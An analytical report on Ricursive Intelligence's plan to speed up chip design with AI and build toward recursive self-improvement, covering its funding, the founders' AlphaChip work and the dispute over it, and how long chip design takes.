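# Ricursive Intelligence's plan for recursive self-improvement through AI-designed chips

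## What does Ricursive Intelligence say it is building?

Ricursive Intelligence is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI for designing computer chips. Anna Goldie, its chief executive, and Azalia Mirhoseini, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and launched it publicly that December. The two had worked together at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and later at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are best known for AlphaChip, a Google project they led that used AI to lay out parts of Google's own AI chips. Richard Socher's Recursive, spelled with an "e", is a different company that works on automating AI research. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes its coding model.

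Ricursive Intelligence's name, spelled to begin with the company's initials, refers to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then does the same. Ricursive plans to do this through hardware. "AI models design the next generation of chips", Ricursive Intelligence (2025) wrote in its launch release, and the new chips then "train more advanced AI models". Those models in turn design better chips. The company says its goal is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Other companies pursue recursive self-improvement in software. OpenAI, for example, was working on an "automated AI researcher" in January 2026, according to a New York Times story that The Star ran as *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI*.

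The argument that better chips lead to better AI rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as more computation goes into training and running them. In a January 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini argued that chips suited to the models they run provide more useful computation, so the next generation of AI arrives sooner. The hosts work for Sequoia, the venture capital firm that led the company's first funding round, and they asked few hard questions. Goldie gave the GPU, the processor on which most AI runs, as an example of the present waste. Engineers first designed it for graphics, and people later found that it was also good at multiplying the large matrices inside neural networks. The founders would prefer co-design, which means developing an AI model and its chip together so that each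 suits the other. They say that slow chip design prevents this because AI methods have moved on by the time a new chip is ready.

The definition of recursive self-improvement allows for human involvement, but The New York Times described both Ricursive and Recursive as trying to build AI that improves itself without human help. Div Garg, who runs a San Francisco start-up called AGI, told the newspaper that existing efforts are still a very long way from that and work well only on very specific tasks. The founders' own account of the near term is more modest. When asked on the podcast what human chip engineers would do in future, Goldie compared them to programmers using AI coding tools, who may write less code by hand but get much more done.

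### The money

Investors backed this plan before the company had a product. The launch release of 2 December 2025 announced a seed round (a start-up's first substantial outside funding) of $35 million, led by Sequoia at a valuation of $750 million. Eight weeks later the company's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), announced a further $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, including the new money. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the second round, joined by DST Global, Sequoia and NVentures, the venture capital arm of the chipmaker Nvidia. The New York Times reported that the company had fewer than ten staff at the time.

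The price of Ricursive's shares is evidence about the founders' reputation more than about any technology, because investors were paying such sums for very young AI companies generally. Humans&, a three-month-old San Francisco start-up whose founders came from other AI labs, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in January, the same month as Ricursive's round. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, therefore put too much weight on the price in reasoning that Ricursive must have something, or it would not have received $335 million. The October 2026 coverage gives no later valuation. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AI in chip design, still gave the $4 billion from the January round.

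### How engineers make a chip

The launch release promised a platform that speeds up every stage of semiconductor design. There are a good many of them.

Chip design starts with the architecture. Engineers decide what the chip should do and how, including how many arithmetic units it needs, how much memory to put near them, and how data will travel between the two. Other engineers turn those decisions into RTL (register-transfer level), which is code that describes what the chip's circuits do, before anyone lays them out physically. A line of RTL might specify that on the next clock tick the chip adds two stored numbers and keeps the sum. Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design does what its specification says. Engineers do much of it by simulating the design on huge numbers of inputs, and they continue while other work goes on. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*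 describes verification as the longest stage. This caution is reasonable because a chip can't be rewired after it is made.

In synthesis, software translates the RTL into a list of elementary logic gates and the connections between them. Floorplanning sets where the large blocks of the chip sit on the silicon, and placement then sets the position of each of the much smaller components. Mirhoseini said on the podcast that a single block of a chip can have millions of elements to place and connect. Routing draws the metal wires that join the components, in many stacked layers. Static timing analysis calculates whether signals reach every part of the circuit in time, without simulating the circuit's operation. If a signal arrives late, engineers move components, redraw wires or go back to the RTL, so in practice they repeat some of these stages many times.

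Tape-out is when the team sends the finished design for manufacture. The factory then spends months building the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer, and engineers test what comes back. The company's promise to accelerate design does not include those months.

Engineers do most of this work with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which Synopsys and Cadence dominate. Both firms are adding AI to their products, and one of the podcast's hosts asked how Ricursive would compete. Goldie answered that the company wants to optimise several stages together rather than replace one module at a time. This is appealing because a tool that only places components has to work with whatever list of gates it receives, even where a slightly different list would have allowed much shorter wires. Optimising stages together is also a far larger undertaking than AlphaChip, which, as Mirhoseini acknowledged,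 dealt with one part of the physical layout.

The company intends to use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for the stages of chip design that involve writing and reading code. Much of the rest is a search through an enormous number of possible arrangements under physical constraints, for which Mirhoseini said language models would not be sufficient. The company plans to build specialised AI for those stages. The tools that lay out and measure each version of a design must be fast for a language model to try out many versions.

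### The three phases

The founders have said the business will change as it grows. "The first phase of the company is just to accelerate chip design", Goldie told the New York Times. On the podcast, Mirhoseini named Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek as the sort of customers she hoped to have in this phase, since they already design chips and would like to do it faster. She did not say that any of the four had signed up.

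The second phase is for companies that have no chip designers. Ricursive calls it "designless", by analogy with "fabless". A fabless company designs chips and pays someone else to manufacture them. Goldie said people in the industry once thought every serious chipmaker needed its own factory, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it possible for firms like Nvidia to grow enormous without one. A designless company would outsource the whole design of its chip as well as the manufacturing. The investor Sequoia Capital says on its current page about the company, *Ricursive Intelligence*, that clients choose the trade-offs that matter to them, for instance between speed and power use, and receive a design that is ready to build.

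The idea is attractive because it could save labour. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of designing a chip for 5-nanometre manufacturing at $450 million to $500 million, of which roughly 50% to 70% pays for people. On those figures, which come from an investor with a stake in the answer, a customer spends between $225 million and $350 million on engineers before any chips are made for sale. Only the largest companies can justify that. Goldie said that companies running AI models at great scale would benefit from their own chips, but that this now takes in-house teams of hundreds or thousands of experts. She and Mirhoseini expect that much cheaper design would lead to a "Cambrian explosion" of custom chips, a reference to the period when most major animal groups appear in the fossil record. Goldie's examples included chips for augmented-reality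 headsets, hearing aids and use in space. Mirhoseini added that the customer must run its workload at sufficient scale.

Companies already outsource chip design. OpenAI, for example, developed its Jalapeño chip with the chip company Broadcom, as Huxiu notes. Ricursive proposes to have AI do most of the work that engineers at Broadcom and similar companies do, cheaply enough for many more customers. A competitor, Architect Labs, also uses the word "designless", and included the phrase "designless silicon" in an August 2026 press release.

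In the third phase, Ricursive would become its own customer. If the company can design chips very quickly, Goldie asked in the New York Times, "Why not build our own chips? Why not train our own models?" She put it as a question and gave no date. Only this phase would justify the company's name, because only then would the whole loop run inside one organisation. Until then, customers would own the better chips and train their own models on them, and Ricursive would benefit from the improvement as any buyer of computing power does.

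Ricursive is asking its first customers to help finance a competitor. Designless customers might stop buying chips from Nvidia and AMD, and in the third phase Ricursive would make chips itself. Huxiu says that start-ups delivering their own designs or chips instead of selling tools wait longer for revenue, and that chipmakers may see them as rivals, making it harder to find partners and obtain data. Nvidia's investment shows that one chipmaker was willing to get involved, though a venture stake can also be a cheap way to watch a possible rival.

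The data matter because AI learns chip design from examples, and most good examples are confidential. Goldie said on the podcast that customers are willing to share their designs, but that Ricursive does not want to train on them, to keep each customer's data private and separate from the others'. It would instead rely on synthetic data, which are examples generated by software, and she expected to produce orders of magnitude more of these than any customer could supply. That would make the company less dependent on chipmakers' goodwill, but only if an AI can learn from synthetic designs what it would learn from real ones. Huxiu's analysts regard real designs, and the engineering experience behind them, as the hardest thing in the industry to reproduce.

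### The first year

The company has changed how it describes itself. In its launch release, it called itself "a frontier AI lab with the mission to transform semiconductor design". Some time after the January funding, it supplied a profile to the Design Automation Conference (DAC), the chip-design industry's main meeting. DAC's *Ricursive* describes the company as "building self-improving systems, starting with chip design". By November 2026, in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, it was calling itself a "full-stack artificial intelligence lab" that works on every layer from the chip to the model and builds self-improving systems by optimising hardware, software and model together.

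Chip design was the mission in the first version, the starting point in the second and one layer among several in the third. AI models have become more central. In the launch release, models designed the chips and the chips would then train models, and the company did not present itself as a developer of general-purpose models. The November announcement introduces a general-purpose model, Ripple-65B Preview, which Ricursive trained from scratch. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The word "superintelligence" appears in the launch release's headline and five more times below it, but not in the November announcement.

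The emphasis on models may not mean much, because the page introduces a language model, and the company's website still summarises its work for search engines as reinventing chip development. The model was not a sudden change of direction either, since the founders said in January that they would build their own language models and were already hiring people to train them. The order of events is more significant. Goldie had said the company would train its own models after the first phase, but Ricursive has now publicly trained one before announcing any result from that phase. The company still relies on other companies' chips, and it designed Ripple to train and run efficiently on Nvidia hardware.

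In January the podcast's hosts asked the founders what they hoped to have accomplished in a year. The founders wanted a first product and strong commercial partnerships. Mirhoseini said the product would speed up the slowest parts of chip design, cover more of the process than existing tools do, and be available to chip designers broadly as well as to the company's partners. With about a month left, Ripple does not meet that description. It is a general-purpose model whose headline result is a score on a coding test. The announcement also mentions a chip design platform, which runs on an internal variant of Ripple, but it is unclear whether anyone outside Ricursive uses it. The launch release, the conference profile and the November announcement name no customer, no chip that has reached tape-out and no chip-design product on sale.

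Two rival start-ups have disclosed more, also in their own press releases. In September 2026 Cognichip began selling a chip-design system called ACI Enterprise and named two semiconductor companies, Renesas and SiTime, as adopters. Architect Labs reported in August that its AI had designed and verified an AI accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another design, so it had not yet gone through tape-out and manufacture as a dedicated chip. Ricursive has published nothing comparable about its platform. Most of the public evidence so far that its founders can do what they describe comes from their years at Google.

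## What does the founders' earlier work at Google show?

Goldie and Mirhoseini started the Google project now called AlphaChip in 2018. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they and their colleagues set out the idea behind their company, predicting that AI would shorten the chip design cycle, with hardware and AI "each fueling advances in the other". Investors treat AlphaChip as evidence that this can work. Sequoia Capital wrote that it had shown how to cut floorplanning from months to hours, and asked what would happen if AI could automate the whole design process. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips, but it is much less clear whether AlphaChip is better than older layout software. Researchers have argued about that for years.

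### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

Google divides each TPU (tensor processing unit, its own chip for training and running AI) into dozens of blocks. A block contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. AlphaChip is a neural network that decides where the macros go. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tries many layouts, gets a score for each, and adjusts towards the choices that scored well.

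The program first divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30. The network then chooses a square for each macro in turn, starting with the largest. It can't choose a square where macros would overlap or where components would fill more than 60% of the space. After all the macros are placed, a simpler program places the standard cells, which it has grouped into a few thousand clusters to save time. It treats the connections between components as springs that pull them together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.

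Only then does the network get its score. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, the paper that made the project famous when *Nature* published it, defined the score as:

R = −Wirelength − λ × Congestion − γ × Density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01. All three terms are penalties, so the best layout has the score closest to zero.

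The wire length in this formula is an estimate called half-perimeter wire length. For each group of pins that a wire must connect, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height. Suppose the pins are at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4). The rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so wires from these pins could meet at (1,1) with lengths of 2, 2 and 3, which matches the estimate exactly. With more pins, the real wire is often longer than the estimate, but it can't be shorter. Moving the third pin down to (1,2) would reduce the estimate to 5. This example leaves out two details of the *Nature* formula, which also adds 1 to each dimension and corrects for groups with many pins.

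AlphaChip has to estimate each layout's quality because it learns from tens of thousands of layouts, and commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one. It still learns slowly because it gets no score until a layout is complete. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as reinforcement learning, but criticises how many attempts it needs. To speed up learning, the founders pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, after which it spent up to six hours on each new block.

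### What Google's engineers made of it

At first the network optimised only half-perimeter wire length, because academic papers reported their results that way. Goldie said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that the TPU engineers were "actually kind of angry" when they saw the results. They cared about wire length after routing, congestion, timing violations, power and area. One of the engineers then devised a fast way to estimate congestion, and the researchers used commercial software to check that layouts with good scores also did well on the engineers' measures. Half-perimeter wire length remained one of three terms in the scoring formula.

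Winning the engineers' trust took longer. Goldie said the researchers showed the engineers new data every week for a couple of years. AlphaChip's layouts looked strange, with macros arranged in curves and rings. The engineer responsible for a block also had to take the blame if an AI layout failed.

The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and those produced by RePlAce, an academic placement program. Commercial software then placed the standard cells and measured the results. In all five blocks, the latest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the engineers' layout. In the first block, for example, it was 84 trillionths of a second late in AlphaChip's layout and 136 trillionths late in the engineers'. In the second block, AlphaChip's layout also used 16% less area and 12% less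 power.

The paper's claim that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics is a little generous. The total lateness of all late signals was worse than in the human layout in three of the five blocks. Power and wire length were better in some blocks and worse in others. Still, AlphaChip took under six hours to do work that took people months, so doing it about as well as they did would have been useful.

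Google's decision to use the layouts in real chips is stronger evidence than this comparison. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Google DeepMind's September 2024 post, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, charts the same three generations and the average reduction in wire length compared with layouts by Google's own engineers. The founders say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each generation. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor, and MediaTek extended the method for its own designs. Goldie said on the podcast that another TPU generation had used AlphaChip since the post. Sequoia repeats the claim of four generations, but the evidence for the fourth is the founders' own statement.

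Engineers who had a lot to lose from a bad layout chose AlphaChip's layouts more and more often, which is good evidence of their quality. This doesn't show that Google needed reinforcement learning to get them, because another program might also have produced better layouts than the human ones.

### The dispute over older methods

The obvious alternative to AlphaChip is simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts with a layout and changes it at random, for instance by swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout, and sometimes keeps ones that make it worse to avoid getting stuck, though less often as the run goes on. In the 2020 paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, even though annealing ran for 18 hours and AlphaChip for six.

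Some of their colleagues at Google disagreed and wrote a paper claiming that a properly implemented version of annealing did better, but in 2022 Google declined to publish it. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then made the case in public, first in a 2023 preprint and again in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He accused the AlphaChip team of cherry-picking and misreporting. Goldie and her colleagues deny this and say that Markov gave no evidence. They add that he co-wrote the rejected Google paper and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and disclosed neither fact in the article. Markov also suggested that Google might have put inferior layouts into TPUs to support the research. Goldie and her colleagues replied, convincingly, that Google cares far more about TPUs, a multi-billion-dollar project, than about a paper.

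*Nature* responded to the complaints in September 2023 by attaching an editor's note to the paper and beginning a second round of peer review. The review finished in April 2024, when, according to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". That September the journal removed the note and published an addendum in which the team explained its method further. Google also released a version of AlphaChip that it had already trained on 20 TPU blocks. The outcome supports the founders against the charge of misconduct, but it doesn't show that their method is better than the alternatives.

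The best evidence on that question comes from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), chip-design researchers at the University of California, San Diego. They compared Google's public AlphaChip code with simulated annealing, human layouts and commercial software, and AlphaChip did poorly. The founders objected to nearly every part of the experiment. The San Diego team repeated the work with those objections in mind and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, an enlarged version of the paper that a journal accepted in December 2025.

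The founders' main complaint was that the first study skipped pre-training. They compared this to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, without ever showing it a game of Go. On Ariane, an open-source processor, AlphaChip without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version produced in six. The San Diego team therefore used Google's pre-trained version in its second study. Pre-training made little difference to how fast AlphaChip learned on Ariane. But on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, AlphaChip learned only with pre-training, so the founders were right that it can matter.

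They also objected that the first study used too little computing power and stopped training too early. It used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with 512 in the *Nature* work, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. The new study used 256 processes and doubled the length of training. It kept to 8 GPUs, citing an earlier paper in which Google's researchers had recommended that set-up. This is still less hardware than Google used, but the team's AlphaChip got a better score on Google's public version of Ariane than the one Google had posted, which suggests that the team trained it properly.

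The founders were right about starting placements. Before AlphaChip runs, commercial software produces a rough layout, which helps group the standard cells into clusters. The first study found that this rough layout shortened the final wires by up to 10%, so AlphaChip seemed to owe some of its success to the commercial tool. Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived because it had piled all the components onto a single point. When they removed the rough layout on a TPU block, they found no loss of quality. The San Diego team no longer finds the effect either.

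None of this changed the main result. The new study covered three designs in each of three manufacturing technologies. It included a 7-nanometre technology because the founders had called the original 45- and 12-nanometre tests out of date. Annealing scored better than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and produced shorter routed wires in seven. AlphaChip did better on total lateness in most cases. On the two larger designs, human layouts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one of those designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours and annealing used about 900.

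Cadence's software did better still, producing the shortest routed wires in eight of the nine cases and never taking more than two hours. The founders had argued that this comparison was unfair because the software came out years after AlphaChip and might have copied it. The San Diego team then tried versions 19.1 and 20.1, which came out before the *Nature* paper, on the 7-nanometre Ariane. Both still produced shorter wires than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues reported a contrary result from a blind study in May 2020, in which Google engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They said licence terms prevented them from publishing a comparison with the vendors' products, so outsiders can't check the result.

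Closed data is the hardest objection to settle. The San Diego team says neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully available as of November 2025. The founders answer that they released the whole method, with two parts as precompiled programs for speed, and reported results on the public Ariane design. They also complained that the San Diego team had ignored or refused more than ten requests for circuit files from the first study. That team says all its data are now public. AlphaChip has its best results on Google's TPU blocks, which are still secret.

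Both sides may be right about the cases they tested. TPU blocks probably resemble one another from one generation to the next, so training on old ones should help with new ones, and Google could keep adding more blocks to the training set. Public designs offer less of that advantage. AlphaChip appears to have worked well for Google, but nobody has used designs that outsiders can examine to show that it is generally better than annealing. This matters for Ricursive because most of its customers would bring designs that look nothing like a TPU.

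### A good score and a good chip

The TPU engineers' original complaint, that half-perimeter wire length was the wrong measure, has held up well. The San Diego team took 30 of AlphaChip's layouts for the 7-nanometre Ariane and ranked them by score and by final quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for routed wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 and 0.09 for the two measures of timing. When the first study reported a similar finding, Goldie and colleagues replied that AI often learns from weak signals, as language models do when they learn to guess the next word. All 30 layouts were also fairly good, which makes any correlation look weaker.

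Even so, a much worse layout can get a better score on the measure AlphaChip was trained to improve. On a 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, a larger processor, AlphaChip's layout scored 0.91 and the human one scored 1.19, where lower is better. But after routing, the human layout needed 6.5 metres of wire, compared with 8.9 for AlphaChip's. Its latest signal was 89 trillionths of a second late, compared with 201 for AlphaChip's.

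Later researchers have run into the same problem. In tests of *EGGPlacer* (2026), another AI placement system, layouts with a shorter half-perimeter length for the macros alone tended to have longer wires after routing. An estimate made after placing the standard cells was more reliable, and AlphaChip's estimate includes those cells in rough form. *See it to Place it* (2026) defends wire length as a target because it is a central source of delay and power use, but accepts that layouts with shorter wires can be harder to route. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) therefore continues through routing and also measures power and timing.

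### How the founders explain the hostility

In January 2026, one of the podcast's hosts asked the founders what was behind the criticism of AlphaChip and which parts of it were valid. Mirhoseini said AI gets this reaction whenever it disrupts a new field. Both founders mentioned the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods which improve with more data and computing eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Goldie said those upset were "people who had developed prior methods in the field", who found it painful to see outsiders do better with simpler approaches. She had expected it to be the engineers whose jobs were at risk.

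The founders may be partly right about why critics are upset. Kahng, for instance, helped to develop RePlAce. But their explanation doesn't address the critics' measurements, and they did not say which criticisms were valid. The bitter lesson doesn't help their case much either, since in the San Diego tests the learning method used far more computing than annealing and still usually produced longer wiring. The founders could reply that AlphaChip keeps improving with practice and annealing does not. To show this, they would need to publish a comparison between a recent AlphaChip and a well-tuned annealer on the same modern blocks. They offered no such comparison on the podcast, although the San Diego team's new results had been accepted the month before.

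### One link in the loop

AlphaChip automated only part of one step of chip design, and it doesn't write RTL or verify designs. Sequoia hopes AI can do for the whole process what AlphaChip did for floorplanning, but that would require solving problems AlphaChip didn't address.

AI helped design the TPUs on which Google trains and runs more advanced AI, such as its Gemini models, but how much it helped is unknown. Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip sped up the design cycle and led to higher-performance chips, but its charts show the number of blocks and the wire length, not how much sooner a TPU was ready or how much faster it trained a model. Shorter wires can reduce delay and power use, but cutting wire length by 5% would not make training 5% faster, because training speed also depends on the number of arithmetic units, the memory and the links between chips, none of which AlphaChip chooses.

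The published work also doesn't show that the chips AlphaChip helped design made AlphaChip itself better. In the *Nature* experiments it trained on Nvidia GPUs, and Goldie attributes its progress from one TPU generation to the next to practice on more blocks. Better TPUs helped Google build better versions of Gemini, but Gemini did not lay out the TPUs.

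## Can AI cut chip design from years to weeks?

Peddie quotes Goldie as saying that Ricursive's "approach compresses design cycles from years to weeks". Fudzilla's *Startup duo gamble on rapid DIY chip design* (2025), published the day after the company's launch, already reported that the founders would let any company create its own chips in weeks. Investors repeat the figure or go beyond it. In *The Race for Self-Improving AI*, Toews announced an investment by Radical Ventures and wrote of going from "a few years to a few weeks". Sequoia Capital asked, "What if chip design took days, not two to three years?"

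The founders are often vaguer than this. In a launch statement that Converge Digest reproduced, Goldie complained about the "multi-year chip design process" without saying how short it could become. On the podcast, Mirhoseini said only that the company would "dramatically accelerate" the process. Goldie also didn't say what kind of chip could be designed in "weeks", which matters because a simple controller for a household appliance is far easier to design than a processor for training AI.

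### What takes the time and money

According to Sequoia Capital, design takes 12 to 24 months for chips that use older manufacturing technology and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced. Lightspeed's *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (2026) gives two to three years or more for the fastest chips. Both investors have a reason to make current chip design look slow, but Huxiu gives a similar range of 18 to 24 months.

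Experts interviewed by Huxiu said that writing and verifying the RTL can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year design. If AI did that work instantly, the other stages would still take 10 to 12 months. Cutting the total to eight weeks means working 13 times faster on average, so AI has to speed up nearly every stage.

The same reasoning applies to cost. Sequoia puts the average cost of designing a chip at $200 million to $250 million for 7-nanometre manufacturing and $600 million to $650 million for 3-nanometre. Labour accounts for 50% to 70% of this, and EDA software for another 5% to 15%. If AI replaced all the labour for free, a 3-nanometre design would still cost between $180 million and $325 million, and a 7-nanometre one between $60 million and $125 million. That is a large saving, but a small hearing-aid company still could not afford to design an advanced chip. Ricursive would have to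 reduce the other costs too, and it would also have to pay for the computing power its AI needs.

### The two loops

The founders' method amounts to one loop inside another. In the inner loop, an AI proposes a change to a design, a fast tool measures the effect, and the AI uses the result to choose its next change. In the outer loop, the AI learns from each problem it solves, so its first guesses on the next one are better. AlphaChip did this on a small scale when it pre-trained on old TPU blocks. Mirhoseini said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that this was when the founders saw the potential for a company, because an AI can practise on more chip problems than any person could see in a lifetime.

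Today's chip design tools are too slow for the inner loop, in which an AI changes a design and checks the result. Huxiu notes that a circuit that looks better after synthesis is often no better after layout, and that finding this out can take days. An AI that waits a day for each result can try 365 changes in a year, while one that waits a second can try 86,400 in a day. Ricursive therefore wants very fast tools that its language models can call.

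Fast tools would also help with the shortage of training data. Goldie said that the available open-source designs are "not that interesting or meaningful", and Ricursive plans to use synthetic data instead of customers' designs. Software can generate millions of circuits, but each is useful for training only if something can grade it. The founders previously worked on synthetic data for coding at Anthropic and Google. A computer can often grade a program by running it, and a fast timing tool could grade a chip layout in a similar way.

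Practising on generated circuits should work better for some design stages than for others. Software can measure the wire length and timing of any circuit, however artificial. Verification is harder to practise this way because the AI needs a realistic specification as well as a circuit, and real specifications are often incomplete or ambiguous. The AI could also become good at laying out generated circuits without getting as good at real ones. Ricursive could test for this by trying its tools on customers' designs without training on them, but it has not published such a test.

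### A fast tool for timing

Nvidia has published an example of a fast chip-design tool, a static timing analysis engine that runs on a GPU. *INSTA*, the paper by Lu, Guo and colleagues that describes the engine, won a best-paper award at the 2025 Design Automation Conference.

A timing tool first calculates how much each gate and wire delays a signal, then adds up the delays along the paths through the circuit. For example, one signal might reach a gate after 170 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and take 40 to get through, while another arrives after 140 and takes 80. They come out at 210 and 220, so the tool carries the later time, 220, forward to the next gate. If the deadline is 200, the later signal is 20 picoseconds late.

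No two manufactured gates are exactly alike, so INSTA treats each arrival time as a range, with a mean and a standard deviation (σ). The means add up along a path, and so do the squares of the standard deviations:

σ² at output = σ² at input + σ² of gate

If the incoming signal has a standard deviation of 3 picoseconds and the gate has one of 4, the combined standard deviation is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². INSTA then uses an arrival time 15 picoseconds, or three standard deviations, later than the mean.

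INSTA copies the delays of the gates and wires from an existing tool, such as Synopsys's PrimeTime, which takes about 10 minutes for a design with millions of gates. It then adds them up for many parts of the circuit at once. On a 3-nanometre design with 15 million pins (the points where wires meet gates), this took about 0.1 seconds, and the results had a correlation of 0.999 with PrimeTime's. The worst error was 48 picoseconds. With a full correction for overly cautious assumptions about the chip's clock, INSTA took 1.2 seconds and its worst error fell to 4 picoseconds.

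PrimeTime took 68 minutes to analyse the same design, about 40,000 times as long as INSTA's fastest run, but Lu and colleagues warn against this comparison because PrimeTime was also calculating the delays that INSTA copies. In their fairer comparison, which used a commercial process that repeatedly resizes gates to save power, INSTA was 25 times faster than PrimeTime, including the time spent estimating new delays. Because the estimates were imperfect, INSTA's worst error grew from 3 to 59 picoseconds during the process. Engineers can correct this by copying fresh delays from PrimeTime, which takes another 10 minutes.

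Time saved in one step can easily be lost in the others. When Lu and colleagues connected INSTA to a placement program, INSTA added up the delays in 0.1 seconds, but a separate timing program took 28 seconds to prepare them and transferring them took 14. The placement program produced better layouts with INSTA, but each timing update took 50% longer. The researchers were not trying to save time in this experiment, and they say closer integration would reduce the extra time. Building the whole set of tools together, as Ricursive intends, is a sensible way to get that integration.

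INSTA can also calculate how much each gate contributes to the total lateness, much as training a neural network involves calculating how to change each weight. Lu and colleagues used this to choose which gates to resize in four small public designs. Their method left up to 15% less total lateness than PrimeTime's own optimiser and changed 35% to 68% fewer gates. For an AI in the inner loop, knowing where to make a change could be as useful as finding out faster whether the change helped.

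Ricursive calls itself "the team behind" INSTA in its DAC profile, which is only partly true. The paper's first author, Yi-Chen Lu, very probably works at Ricursive now, since a podcast host named a "Yi-Chen" among its first recruits. But Lu and four co-authors did the work at Nvidia, and one of the four, Haoxing (Mark) Ren, has since founded a rival company, Agentrys.

Ricursive's timing engine may not be the same as INSTA. The company discussed its engine at an investor event that Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April. Summaries of the talk give the speed-up as either more than 1,000 times or 100,000 times. Neither number means much without the details of the comparison, since INSTA could be called 25 or 40,000 times faster than PrimeTime, depending on the comparison. DAC's profile and Ricursive Intelligence's November announcement give no test results for the engine.

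### The fastest designs so far

Architect Labs has come closest to showing that AI can design a chip in weeks. Its AI took two weeks to write and verify all the RTL for Redwood, its accelerator for robots and drones. That work can take people 12 to 14 months on a complex chip. Architect Labs says the tests covered over 95% of the code and of the functions on its checklist, and that the first version it loaded onto an FPGA had no bugs. When the architects change the specification, the AI can rebuild the hardware and repeat all the checks except full-chip tests in under 48 hours. Commercial EDA tools limit the speed of those tests, which supports the founders' view that the tools have to become faster along with the AI.

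Redwood's two weeks cover only the middle of the design process. They start after the architects have written the specification, and they exclude the floorplanning, placement and routing that a dedicated chip would need, because an FPGA comes with its circuits already on the silicon. Architect Labs projects that an 8-nanometre Redwood chip would do 3.4 times as much work per unit of energy as an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots, but nobody has made that chip.

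OpenAI and Broadcom took a much larger chip, Jalapeño, all the way to tape-out. It is a data-centre chip for running language models, and OpenAI (2026) says the process took nine months from initial design. The company believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, reported that nine months was half the usual time.

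OpenAI's nine-month figure depends on when counting starts. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that design work began in mid-2024 and that tape-out came about 16 months after the first team members were hired. The figure therefore seems to leave out about seven months of hiring and early work. Anyone who promises to design a chip in weeks should also say whether that includes deciding what to build.

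It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI, because OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, and does not say how much time each factor saved. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI tried out different circuit versions, shortened the cycle of design and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits to fit more computing power on the chip. The final checks before tape-out used standard EDA software, according to Huxiu.

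Nine months is unlikely to remain the record. If Shan and colleagues' dates are right, tape-out was in about autumn 2025, so the engineers were using AI models that are now more than a year old. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits used in Jalapeño, and described using the models to design a processor core from a specification. AI could plausibly soon cut the design time of an advanced chip to a few months. Cutting it to weeks would require similar progress in physical layout and final checks, which nobody has yet shown for a chip of Jalapeño's size.

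### After the design is finished

Once Ricursive has delivered a design, someone has to manufacture the chip, package it, test it and install it in a data centre. Judging by OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, it takes about a year to get from tape-out to first use, though a more experienced team might be faster. Jalapeño taped out in about autumn 2025, and OpenAI had samples running AI models in its laboratory by June 2026. In August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start deploying it by the end of the year.

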